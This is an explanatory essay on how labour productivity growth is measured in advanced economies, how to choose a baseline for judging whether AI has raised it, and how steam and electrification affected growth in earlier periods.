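# Labour productivity growth in advanced economies and how to recognise a transformational shock

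## What labour productivity is and how its growth is counted

Labour productivity is the amount of goods and services an economy produces per hour of work, adjusted for inflation. Economists track it because raising it is one of the few ways a population can earn more over the long run without working longer. In rich countries it has usually grown by 1 to 3 percent a year, and even electrification and computing changed that rate by only a percentage point or two. Any effect of artificial intelligence on growth may therefore be small, and a careless choice of measure can easily produce a difference just as large.

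### Output, hours and workers

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, gives the official American definition of labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked. Real output is output adjusted to remove the effect of rising prices. The hours cover everyone who works, including the self-employed and people who help unpaid in a family business. They include coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid holidays.

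Imagine an island with 1,000 workers, each of whom works 1,500 hours a year. Together they put in 1.5 million hours and produce goods worth $60 million, or $40 an hour. The next year output, valued at unchanged prices, rises 3 percent to $61.8 million, while hours rise 1 percent to 1.515 million. Output per hour is now $40.79, a gain of 1.98 percent. Simple subtraction gives almost the same answer:

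growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of output − growth of hours = 3 − 1 = 2 percent

The exact calculation is 1.03 / 1.01 − 1, but at rates this low subtraction gives nearly the same result. Output also has to be adjusted for inflation. If the island's prices rose 4 percent as well, its sales would come to about $64.3 million, and productivity growth calculated from unadjusted sales would be overstated at 6 percent. Productivity can rise even in a downturn. If output falls 2 percent and employers cut hours by 4 percent, output per hour rises by about 2 percent.

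Output per worker is a different measure, and it can give a different growth rate for the same year. Suppose the island's extra hours came from 30 new part-timers working 500 hours each. Output per worker is then $61.8 million divided by 1,030, or $60,000, the same as the year before, even though output per hour grew by 2 percent.

For this reason, the OECD prefers hours actually worked to a count of people in its *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels*. Countries differ in how common part-time work is and how long a normal working week is. Germany and the Netherlands, where many people work part-time, rank lower on output per worker than on output per hour. The choice also affects measured growth. According to the OECD, GDP per hour rose faster than GDP per person employed in nearly all countries between 2001 and 2017.

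### Which part of the economy

The headline American figure covers only the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, general government, non-profit institutions and households. The sector made up about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Most of the exclusions are due to measurement problems. A government department seldom sells what it produces, so statisticians estimate its output largely from what it pays its staff. Output estimated this way tends to move with labour, so measured productivity hardly changes, whatever the staff achieve. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, a survey of the evidence on long-run growth, describes productivity growth in government as zero "more or less by assumption". Housing is difficult to include because the national accounts count the rent homeowners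 would otherwise have paid as output, but record no hours worked to produce it.

International comparisons more often use GDP per hour for the whole economy, which usually gives a lower growth rate. If three quarters of an economy raises its productivity by 2 percent a year and the remaining quarter shows no growth because of how its output is estimated, productivity in the whole economy grows by roughly 1.5 percent. Comparing an American business-sector figure with a European whole-economy figure could therefore create a spurious gap of half a percentage point. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) studies a "market economy" that excludes government, education, health and real estate, because countries measure those activities in ways that are hard to compare.

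### Quarterly, yearly and long-run rates

Even for a single sector, the same data can give several growth rates. The most prominent number in a quarterly release is usually the annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's rate. If productivity grows by q in a quarter, the annualised rate is (1 + q)⁴ − 1. The four-quarter rate compares productivity in a quarter with productivity in the same quarter a year earlier. The two rates can differ widely.

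| Quarter | Growth on previous quarter | Index (start = 100) | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 101.2 | 4.9% |
| Second | 0.1% | 101.3 | 0.4% |
| Third | −0.2% | 101.1 | −0.8% |
| Fourth | 0.7% | 101.8 | 2.8% |

The annualised rates look like a boom, a stall, a decline and a recovery, but the four-quarter rate at the end of the year is an unremarkable 1.8 percent. Annualising also multiplies errors by about four, so if statisticians later revise one quarter's output by a quarter of a percent, the annualised rate changes by about one percentage point.

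For longer periods economists use the average compound rate, the steady rate that would take the index from its first value to its last. Over n years it is (last / first)^(1/n) − 1. An index that rises from 100 to 120 in ten years has grown by 1.84 percent a year, less than the 2 percent found by dividing 20 by 10, because each year's growth builds on the previous year's. An average that starts in a slump and ends in a boom mixes recovery with trend, so Jones measures from one business-cycle peak to another.

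Growth rates are percentages, so changes in them need a separate unit, the percentage point. If growth goes from 1.5 to 2 percent a year, it has risen by half a percentage point. Headline writers may instead call this a 33 percent rise, because 2 is a third larger than 1.5.

Half a point sounds like very little, but compounding makes it matter. At a constant growth rate g, productivity doubles when (1 + g)^t = 2, and solving for the number of years t gives

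t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 1 percent a year, doubling takes 70 years. It takes 47 years at 1.5 percent, 35 at 2 percent and 23 at 3 percent. After 30 years, an economy growing at 2 percent produces 16 percent more per hour than one that started level with it and grew at 1.5 percent.

Productivity growth also affects government budgets, because tax revenue rises with output while existing debt does not. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, projected in 2022 that if productivity growth were half a percentage point above the baseline, the ratio of federal debt to GDP would be about 40 percent lower by 2052 (cited in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, 2025).

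Wages are more loosely tied to productivity. Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers, so if that share holds steady, average real pay and productivity grow together. But the share can change, and average pay can rise without the typical worker gaining much. Workers also spend their pay on consumer goods, whose prices may rise faster than those of output as a whole. The National Academies note that American wage growth has lagged productivity growth for the past 20 to 30 years.

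### Where growth in output per hour comes from

An hour of work may yield more because the worker has better equipment, because the worker is more skilled, or because people have found a better way of combining the two. Growth accounting, which Robert Solow set out in 1957, separates these sources. In the form that Fernald and colleagues use, the identity is

growth of labour productivity = α × growth of capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth of labour composition + TFP growth

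Here α is capital's share of income, the part of revenue that goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and other assets, and 1 − α is labour's share. The first term is capital deepening. The second measures the effect of changes in who is working. To estimate it for each industry, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into 192 groups by age, sex, education and whether they are self-employed, and weights each group's hours by its pay. An hour from an experienced engineer therefore counts for more than an hour from a school-leaver. The last term, total factor productivity (TFP), is the growth that remains after subtracting the other two.

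In the island example, output grew 3 percent and hours 1 percent, so labour productivity grew 2 percent. Capital also grew 3 percent, its share of income was 0.4, and a better-educated workforce raised labour composition by 0.5 percent. Capital per hour therefore grew 2 percent, and capital deepening contributed 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points to productivity growth. Labour composition contributed 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, and TFP accounts for the remaining 0.9 points.

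That 0.9 is calculated as a remainder, not observed directly. It includes the effects of better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers and capital to more efficient firms, and any error in the other figures, although economists often treat it as a measure of technology. It also includes short-lived changes in how hard firms work their staff and machines. Treating it as pure technical progress requires further assumptions, chiefly that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs would exactly double output.

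A more basic reason for caution about the split between capital and TFP is that firms often buy machines because a new technique has made machines more profitable. In the identity, the resulting output counts as capital's contribution, even though the firms would not have invested without the new technique. Jones raises this objection to the standard accounts, as do Fernald and colleagues, and both use a second version that at least partly addresses it.

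The second version relies on the ratio of capital to output. In the standard growth model this ratio settles at a constant level in the long run, which means that capital and output grow at the same rate. Leave labour composition aside for a moment and call the growth rate of output per hour g. Capital per hour must then also grow at g, and the identity becomes

g = αg + TFP growth

Moving αg to the left gives (1 − α)g = TFP growth, and therefore

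g = TFP growth / (1 − α)

Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the investment that better technology brings about. On the island, better methods first raise output per hour by 0.9 percent. Because the same equipment now produces more, the return on capital rises, and firms invest until capital has also grown by 0.9 percent. This adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 points of output, which justifies a little more capital, which adds another 0.14, and so on. Together with the initial 0.9, these shrinking additions sum to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Growth in labour composition leads to more investment in the same way, so it now contributes its full 0.5 points, and the total is again 2 percent. The second method therefore attributes three quarters of the island's growth to TFP, while the first attributed less than half to it from the same data.

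The long-run formula holds only once capital has had time to adjust, and it doesn't show how long that takes. The ratio of capital to output is also not perfectly constant in practice. It can drift if equipment keeps getting cheaper, for example, and it may rise quickly during an investment boom. Output per hour then grows faster for a while even if TFP has not improved, but each additional machine adds less than the one before, and without better technology the extra growth ends. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that such a temporary surge could give a misleading impression of an economy's long-term path.

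### Catching up, and two kinds of gain

A country can also grow quickly without any new technology. Jones calls the richest countries of a given period the "frontier" and uses the United States to represent them over most of the last century. A frontier economy already uses the best available methods, so it can improve only as fast as those methods do. A poorer country can grow faster by adopting methods the frontier already uses. If it starts at half the frontier's productivity and closes the gap in 30 years, while the frontier grows at 1.5 percent a year, its growth will average 3.9 percent a year. This catch-up growth fades as the gap closes. Some gaps never close, because laws, schooling and institutions differ, but Fernald and colleagues argue that even then a country's long-run growth rate should roughly match the frontier's. Fast growth is therefore better evidence of a new technology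 in the United States than in a country that still has much to copy.

At the frontier, it matters most whether a technology raises the level of productivity once or keeps raising it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a one-time gain in level. Better light made work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing bulbs. Once they all had them, growth returned to its earlier rate, but output per hour was permanently higher.

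A general-purpose technology, as Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define it, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The electric dynamo, for example, replaced the belts that carried power from steam engines to machines, and then allowed factory owners to rearrange their factories. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, each fading as the next begins. Growth stays high for as long as the inventions keep coming, which may be decades but not necessarily forever. Baily and colleagues put research tools, such as the microscope, in a separate class, because cheaper discovery can sustain faster growth across many fields. In their view, generative AI has features of both classes, though they leave open how quickly it will affect productivity.

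In early data, a rise in the level of productivity is hard to distinguish from a permanent rise in its growth rate. If baseline growth is 1.5 percent a year, a hypothetical technology that raises the level by 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years, would lift growth to about 2.5 percent during that decade. A second technology that permanently raised the growth rate to 2.5 percent would produce nearly the same figures over those ten years.

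| Output per hour (start = 100) | Baseline | Level gain of 10% | Lasting rise in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 116 | 128 | 128 |
| After 20 years | 135 | 148 | 164 |
| After 30 years | 156 | 172 | 210 |

For the first decade, both economies grow at about 2.5 percent a year, so their growth rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

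## Establishing the usual rate of growth

The 1.5 percent baseline in that example was an assumption. For a real economy, an analyst has to choose the baseline from the historical record. The American record since the Second World War contains two periods of fast growth and two of slow growth, and the rate was nearly twice as high in the fast periods as in the slow ones.

### The American record since 1947

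Output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since the Second World War, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* Growth has varied a great deal around that average. *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports total factor productivity growth for roughly the same periods, and it rose and fell at the same times as growth in output per hour.

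| Period | Output per hour (% a year) | TFP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–72 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1973–96 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The next ten years | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| The following 15 years, to 2022 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The TFP rates cover 1948–73, 1973–95, 1995–2004 and 2004–23. The first three rates are for the whole business sector, but the last excludes farms.

Most of the first slowdown came from TFP. In the business sector, labour productivity growth fell from 3.34 percent a year in 1948–73 to 1.55 percent in 1973–95, a drop of 1.79 points. TFP growth fell by 1.64 points, more than nine tenths of that drop, while the contribution of capital deepening fell only from 0.97 to 0.79 points. Capital deepening contributed more in the revival of 1995–2004, adding 1.32 points as labour productivity growth returned to 3.26 percent.

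These averages depend on where each period starts and ends. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, gives 2.6 percent for 1953–73 rather than 2.9, largely because starting in 1953 leaves out some years of very fast growth just after the war. It gives 2.4 percent for 2001–07, a period that includes the end of the computing boom and the start of the slowdown. Both sources give an average of 1.6 percent for the years before generative AI, from the business-cycle peak of 2007 to the peak of 2019.

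The economy has also seldom grown at its long-run average of 2.2 percent for an extended period. Economists at the Cleveland Fed fitted a statistical model in which trend growth switches between a low and a high rate, both estimated from the data. They estimated rates of 1.3 and 3.0 percent, with switches in about 1973, 1997 and 2005. On this view, the 2.2 percent average combines two growth regimes and is not the trend rate in either.

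### Longer records and other countries

For earlier years and other countries, the best comparable source is a database that the economists Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat built from national accounts and historians' estimates. *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) uses it to estimate TFP growth and capital deepening back to 1890. Adding the two gives growth in output per hour for the whole economy. The "euro area" here is a group of present-day members, treated as one economy throughout.

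| Period | United States (% a year) | Euro area (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1913 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1913–50 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 1950–75 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1975–95 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1995–2005 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2005–22 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The American rates are lower than those for the nonfarm business sector, mainly because they include government. Over the full 132 years the two economies grew at almost the same pace, 2.1 and 2.2 percent a year, but they had their best decades at different times.

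In *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014) estimate that labour productivity in Britain, then the frontier economy, grew by only 0.7 percent a year between 1890 and the First World War, and TFP by 0.4 percent. In Japan, the least productive of the major economies they compare, labour productivity grew by 2.5 percent a year, mostly through capital accumulation. The familiar range of 1 to 3 percent is therefore a twentieth-century pattern, and growth in a frontier economy can stay below it for decades.

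British growth sped up in about 1959. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2017) point out in *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* that it then held very steady until the late 1990s, while growth in the other large economies was slowing. Japanese growth accelerated in 1956 and again in 1968, but Japan stopped gaining on the United States in the 1990s, when its productivity was still far below the American level. The computing boom raised growth in Britain but apparently not in Japan or the rest of Europe, according to the Banque de France (2015). From the mid-2000s, TFP growth weakened in all these economies.

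### Why post-war Europe and Japan are a poor yardstick

Labour productivity in the euro area grew by 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1975, more than twice the US rate. Most of that growth came from catching up, so it is a poor precedent for an AI boom.

If American growth of 2.3 percent a year is a rough guide to the growth possible from new methods at the time, the other 2.7 points of Europe's 5 percent growth came from catching up with the United States. Over 25 years, that difference nearly doubled European productivity relative to American productivity (1.05 / 1.023, raised to the 25th power, is 1.92).

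The gap was wide because of the war and because American firms had already adopted methods that European firms had not. By Bergeaud's account, fighting destroyed about 1.5 percent of the region's capital stock each year from 1939 to 1945, and more modern factories replaced it. Firms could also buy or copy technology Americans had developed in the 1930s and during the war. American companies' share of patents in France and Germany rose from under 10 percent to about 25 percent just after the war, as firms such as IBM and General Electric moved into those markets. Governments and unions kept wage demands moderate so that companies could reinvest their profits. Capital deepening added 1.5 percentage points a year to European growth, compared with 0.6 in the United States.

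People were also leaving farms for more productive jobs. Card and Freeman, cited by Bergeaud and colleagues, estimated that this shift added about half a percentage point a year to French productivity growth between 1960 and 1979, but only a tenth of a point in Britain and the United States, where fewer people still worked on farms. Japan, too, rebuilt after the war with the help of American technology.

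None of these sources of growth is available to an economy at the frontier. American firms adopting AI have to find its best uses by trial and error, because no richer country has already worked them out for American firms to copy.

Much of the later fall in Europe's growth from 5 percent was the normal end of catch-up. By 1995 an hour of work in the euro area produced $47.10 of output, slightly more than the American $46.60 (in 2015 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices). These figures somewhat overstate Europe's position, because average output per hour tends to be higher when fewer people have jobs and those who do work shorter hours. Europe still had little left to copy, so growth would have slowed even if technology had advanced as fast as before.

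### The best decade at the frontier

The fastest growth on record in a frontier economy came in the United States after 1933. Bergeaud and colleagues put it at around 5 percent a year for both labour productivity and TFP. Part of this growth was recovery from the Great Depression, when productivity had fallen for about five years. If productivity fell by 1 percent a year for five years and then grew by 5 percent a year for eight, its average growth over the 13 years would be only 2.7 percent a year. New products, company research and road building also contributed to the growth of the 1930s, but no one can cleanly separate their effect from the recovery. American growth averaged 3.0 percent a year between 1913 and 1950, a period that covers two wars, the Depression and the recovery.

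After the war, nonfarm productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year over the 25 years to 1972, and at the same rate in the ten years from 1997. Productivity in the wider business sector grew slightly faster, at 3.3 percent a year in both 1948–73 and 1995–2004. Growth was probably a little faster still in some ten-year periods within the earlier span. The best decade that did not start from a deep slump therefore had growth of about 3 percent a year, or slightly more.

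### Explaining the slowdowns

The choice of baseline depends on what caused the two slowdowns. If the causes were likely to last, the slow rate of the 2010s is a fair guide to what would have happened without AI. If they were temporary, growth might have recovered anyway, and using the slow rate as the baseline would wrongly credit AI with that recovery.

The economic historian Robert Gordon argues that growth slowed after 1970 because the great inventions of the previous century could each be introduced only once. Building sewers greatly improves a city's public health, but only the first time. Electricity and the internal combustion engine raised productivity for decades, after which they could add little more. The timing gives this some support, since Bergeaud and colleagues find a sharp break in American productivity growth at the end of the 1960s, before the first oil crisis. The historian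 Joel Mokyr objects that science now has better tools and methods, which should keep producing inventions. The revival of the 1990s also shows that growth can return to its old rate, but it lasted only about a decade, which Gordon takes as support for his view.

Other economists blame the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979. Expensive energy discouraged investment in machinery, particularly in Europe, where the contribution of capital deepening fell from 1.5 to 0.9 points a year. But the break came several years before the first price rise, so oil cannot explain it, and capital deepening fell little in the American business sector.

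In a less familiar explanation, Bourlès and Cette attribute about two thirds of the American slowdown of the late 1960s to a rise in the share of people with jobs and a smaller decline in working hours, both of which tend to lower average output per hour. If they are right, technological progress slowed much less than the raw figures suggest. Other proposed causes include tighter regulation, slower growth in research spending and the completion of the interstate highways. Baily and colleagues conclude that economists have reached no consensus.

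The evidence on the second slowdown is more detailed. John Fernald and others trace it to the end of the computing boom, and TFP growth by industry supports their explanation.

| Industry (TFP growth, % a year) | 1987–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 7.41 | 10.27 | 2.24 |
| All manufacturing | 0.83 | 2.05 | −0.02 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 1.56 | 2.55 | 0.17 |
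| Information | −0.09 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Services | −0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Private nonfarm business | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.64 |

According to Baily and colleagues, manufacturing produced roughly half of American TFP growth between 1987 and 2004, and none on average after that. The computer and electronics industry contributed most to this decline. Growth also collapsed in retail and wholesale trade, where large chains had used computers to reorganise their supply lines and had taken business from less efficient shops. The slowdown began in the mid-2000s, so the financial crisis of 2008 cannot have started it.

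There are two complications. Some of the decline in electronics occurred because high-volume production moved to Asia while American firms kept the design work, which statisticians count in other industries or miss. Growth in the euro area also fell after 2005, from 1.2 to 0.7 percent a year, even though it had never had much of a computing boom. An explanation based only on American chips and retail chains doesn't account for the European slowdown.

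Weak investment is another common explanation for the slowdown, but its direct effect looks small. In Bergeaud's figures, the contribution of capital deepening to American growth fell by only 0.1 percentage points after 2005, while TFP growth fell by 1.1 points. Investment may also have mattered indirectly, because firms that postpone it work with older equipment. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that TFP falls by 3 percent when the average age of equipment rises by one year. If the average age rose by one year over a decade, growth would be about 0.3 points a year lower. But slow technical progress may have caused the weak investment.

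Growth may also have slowed because research has become harder. Bloom and colleagues, and Jones in separate work, argue that each advance now takes more research effort. If so, growth slows unless spending on research keeps rising quickly. But Fort and colleagues find no long-term decline in high-quality patents, which suggests that inventors are still producing good ideas and that the trouble may lie in putting them to use. Andrews and colleagues find some evidence of that, since the most productive firms have kept improving while the rest have fallen further behind. Harder research also doesn't explain the timing well, because a gradual rise in the effort required should produce a gradual slowdown, whereas growth fell suddenly, revived and fell again.

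The shift to services is easier to test. As countries grow richer, more of their workers move into services such as care and hospitality, where productivity has usually grown slowly. But the shift itself has a modest effect. At the rates of 1995–2004, moving 5 percent of the economy from manufacturing to services would lower overall TFP growth by 0.05 × (2.05 − 0.33), or about 0.09 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of 0.88 points after 2004. TFP growth in services also rose over the same period, so the slowdown came mainly from the collapse of TFP growth in manufacturing and trade.

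According to Aghion and colleagues, cited by Bergeaud and colleagues, measurement error accounts for no more than one sixth of the second slowdown. *Long-run TFP Growth* (Cette, Fernald and Mojon, 2020) compares the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan and finds that most of the recent slowdown remains unexplained after adjusting for the quality of labour and capital. The best-supported explanation for the United States is the end of the computing boom, which gives no reason to expect a recovery without some new technology. But so much of the slowdown is unexplained that no one can rule out such a recovery.

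### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the last decade before generative AI. The economist Chad Syverson puts productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, and measuring between the business-cycle peaks of 2007 and 2019 gives 1.6 percent. This rate is recent, and AI cannot have affected it much. But the period includes the aftermath of a severe financial crisis, so the rate may be too low to represent normal growth in the years that followed.

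Anyone who distrusts a baseline drawn from a single decade can use the average for the whole post-war period, which is 2.2 percent. That average includes both slumps and booms, but the booms owed a great deal to earlier technologies such as the computer. A baseline of 2.2 percent therefore in effect assumes that, without AI, something else as useful as the computer would have come along.

Official projections are a third option. In principle they are closest to what a judge needs, because forecasters can allow for an ageing workforce or a new tax law, but they take some work to compare with the headline figure. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that GDP growth will settle at 1.8 percent a year, with 1.4 points coming from labour productivity, according to *Productivity and Politics*, a commentary from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. But CBO's *The Economic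 Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) defines this productivity as output per member of the labour force across the whole economy, not output per hour in the nonfarm business sector.

Output per worker grew about 0.3 points a year more slowly in the whole economy than in the nonfarm business sector between 1953 and 2019, and the White House expects a difference of 0.5 points over the next decade. Adding these differences to CBO's 1.4 percent gives a rough equivalent of 1.7 to 1.9 percent for the nonfarm business sector, provided that the working week stays the same length.

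That figure includes some effect from AI. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the agency expects this to make output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. A baseline should show growth without the new technology, and subtracting the 0.1 points leaves 1.6 to 1.8 percent. Comparing actual growth with a baseline that includes them would understate AI's contribution.

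The White House projects much higher growth, at 2.9 percent a year until 2036. Its projection combines the expected effects of AI, deregulation and tax cuts without giving a separate figure for any of them. Because AI's share can't be removed, the projection is useful as a forecast to check later but not as a baseline.

Now suppose that nonfarm productivity grows by 2.3 percent a year.

| Baseline | Rate (% a year) | Growth of 2.3% is | Output per hour after ten years, compared with baseline |
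|---|---|---|---|
| The 2010s | 1.5 | 0.8 points faster | 8% higher |
| CBO, converted and without AI | about 1.7 | 0.6 points faster | 6% higher |
| Post-war average | 2.2 | 0.1 points faster | 1% higher |
| White House projection | 2.9 | 0.6 points slower | 6% lower |

Productivity growth at this rate is a boom compared with the 2010s, when it was a third slower. It is also a return to the post-war average, and it falls short of the White House projection. People who agree on every official statistic can therefore disagree about whether anything has happened, because they are comparing growth with different baselines.

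A baseline can also move unintentionally. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains that the agency starts from a weighted average of the past 25 years of TFP growth, then adds the effects of new policies and other large changes. In a simplified version with equal weights, five years of the computing boom at 1.5 percent followed by 20 slow years at 0.6 percent would average about 0.8 percent. After five more slow years, the boom would no longer be included and the average would fall to 0.6 percent, even though growth had not changed since the boom ended. If AI raised growth instead, the fast years would gradually enter the average and raise the baseline, so the gain measured relative to the baseline would shrink.

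Shorter rolling averages have the same problem. The American Action Forum calculates that nonfarm productivity growth averaged 2.0 percent from 2016 to the middle of 2026. That may describe recent growth fairly, but the period includes the pandemic and several years of generative AI, so the average is a poor measure of what growth would have been without either.

A fixed rate of about 1.5 or 1.6 percent is the most defensible baseline for estimating AI's contribution, because it comes from the years just before AI arrived and the main explanations for the slowdown give little reason to expect a quick recovery. But it is at the low end of the plausible range, so any gain measured from it could include a recovery unrelated to AI. Repeating the calculation with 2.2 percent shows how much the estimate depends on the baseline. A gain of 0.8 points would require growth of about 2.3 or 2.4 percent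 with the lower baseline, but 3.0 percent with the higher one, which is about as fast as in the best post-war decades.

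## Measuring past technologies: steam, electricity and computers

A gain of 0.8 percentage points a year, the figure used in the last calculation, would be about twice steam's largest contribution to British growth and less than half of computing's largest contribution to American growth. These estimates come from an extended form of growth accounting. The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used it to measure the effect of computers, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied it to steam engines and railways.

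The method separates capital that embodies the new technology from all other capital, and the industry that produces it from all other industries:

contribution = (income share of the new capital × its growth per worker) + (output share of the producing industry × that industry's TFP growth)

The first term is capital deepening, the gain from giving each worker more steam power or computers. The second is the gain from producing the technology itself more cheaply. Users may also benefit in ways neither term includes, for example by reorganising a factory around its new machines. These gains, which economists call spillovers, are counted in the TFP of the rest of the economy, where they are hard to separate from everything else that raises it.

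A technology's contribution in the growth accounts also differs from the amount by which it raised growth. Without steam engines, mill owners would have built more waterwheels, and some of the growth would have happened anyway. Crafts warns that the accounts cannot show how much computers raised growth, because nobody knows what firms would have bought instead.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about 90 percent of all power. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of the steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

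Cost explains much of the delay. In the textile mills around Manchester, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. High-pressure engines used much less, but they required better boilers. Arthur Woolf pioneered them in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive for the tin mines there. High-pressure engines did not make economic sense in textile mills until the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into it. The annual cost of a horsepower fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

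While steam was a small part of the economy, even a rapid increase in the number of engines added little to growth. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. In the earlier period, income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so capital deepening contributed 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. In the later period, the share was 2.2 percent, and the same growth rate contributed 0.09 points.

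Crafts estimates the TFP term by calculating how much money cheaper steam power saved. In 1900 prices, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives a saving of £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Railways, which at first depended entirely on steam, had a larger effect for a time. The first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital was worth 30 percent of GDP.

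| Contribution to British growth (points a year) | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts (2004) concludes in *Steam as a general purpose technology* that steam had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. His accounts imply that output per worker was growing by a little over 1 percent a year in the mid-nineteenth century, so at its peak steam accounted for roughly a third of that growth.

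These estimates leave out spillovers. Crafts thinks they were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial centres. Spillovers were probably larger later in the century, when better engines made bigger factories practical and steamships cut the cost of trade. Including spillovers would raise steam's total contribution but make the early decades look even less important by comparison.

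### From the central shaft to a motor on each machine

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity supplied only a little more than half the power in American factories in 1919. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper that compared the dynamo with the computer. He drew on Warren Devine's work, which traced how factories changed as they switched to electric power.

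A factory in the 1880s usually had one large steam engine or waterwheel, which turned a long shaft beneath the ceiling. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, so owners stacked workshops on several floors and braced the walls to hold the heavy equipment overhead. The shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use, and a repair to one part could stop the whole factory.

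Many of the first factory owners to buy electric motors put one in place of the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work unchanged. In the next arrangement, called group drive, there were several motors, and each turned a shorter shaft that drove a group of related machines. A breakdown stopped only one group, but the machines still had to line up beneath a shaft.

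Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through the factory and put everything on one floor. Because the walls no longer had to support shafts, the buildings could be lighter and cheaper. Materials moved faster, with less carrying back and forth, and managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

Most of these gains required a new building, or at least a new layout. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that firms electrified slowly largely because it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $10 in wages, fuel and materials, while a new electric one would need only $8 but would also have to recover $3 in construction costs. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it open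 at $10 is cheaper than replacing it at $11. But a firm that has to build anyway would choose electricity if a new factory with shafts also cost $3 to build, since its total would be $13. If cheaper power later cuts the electric factory's running costs to $6.50, its full cost falls to $9.50, and even the owner of the old factory would save money by rebuilding.

American manufacturers met both conditions after the First World War. From about 1914–17, the real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially, as larger power stations and longer transmission lines cut the cost of supplying it. Manufacturers then invested heavily in new factories in the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose to nearly 80 percent by 1929.

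Productivity rose sharply in the same decade. David and Wright estimate that the trend growth of output per hour in manufacturing rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29. Manufacturing TFP grew by 76 percent over the 1920s, against 22 percent for the private economy as a whole. It accelerated in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than several unrelated inventions. Factories also began to get more output from each dollar of capital, as the switch to lighter buildings and fewer interruptions should have allowed. The ratio of capital to output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups, after rising in all 17 in the first decade of the century.

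### How much of the 1920s boom was electricity?

Electrification and changes in the labour market both affected most of US manufacturing in the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, until war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that the two changes reinforced each other, because fast-moving electric factories were more vulnerable to mistakes and had more use for experienced, reliable staff. If so, nobody can neatly divide the productivity gain between them.

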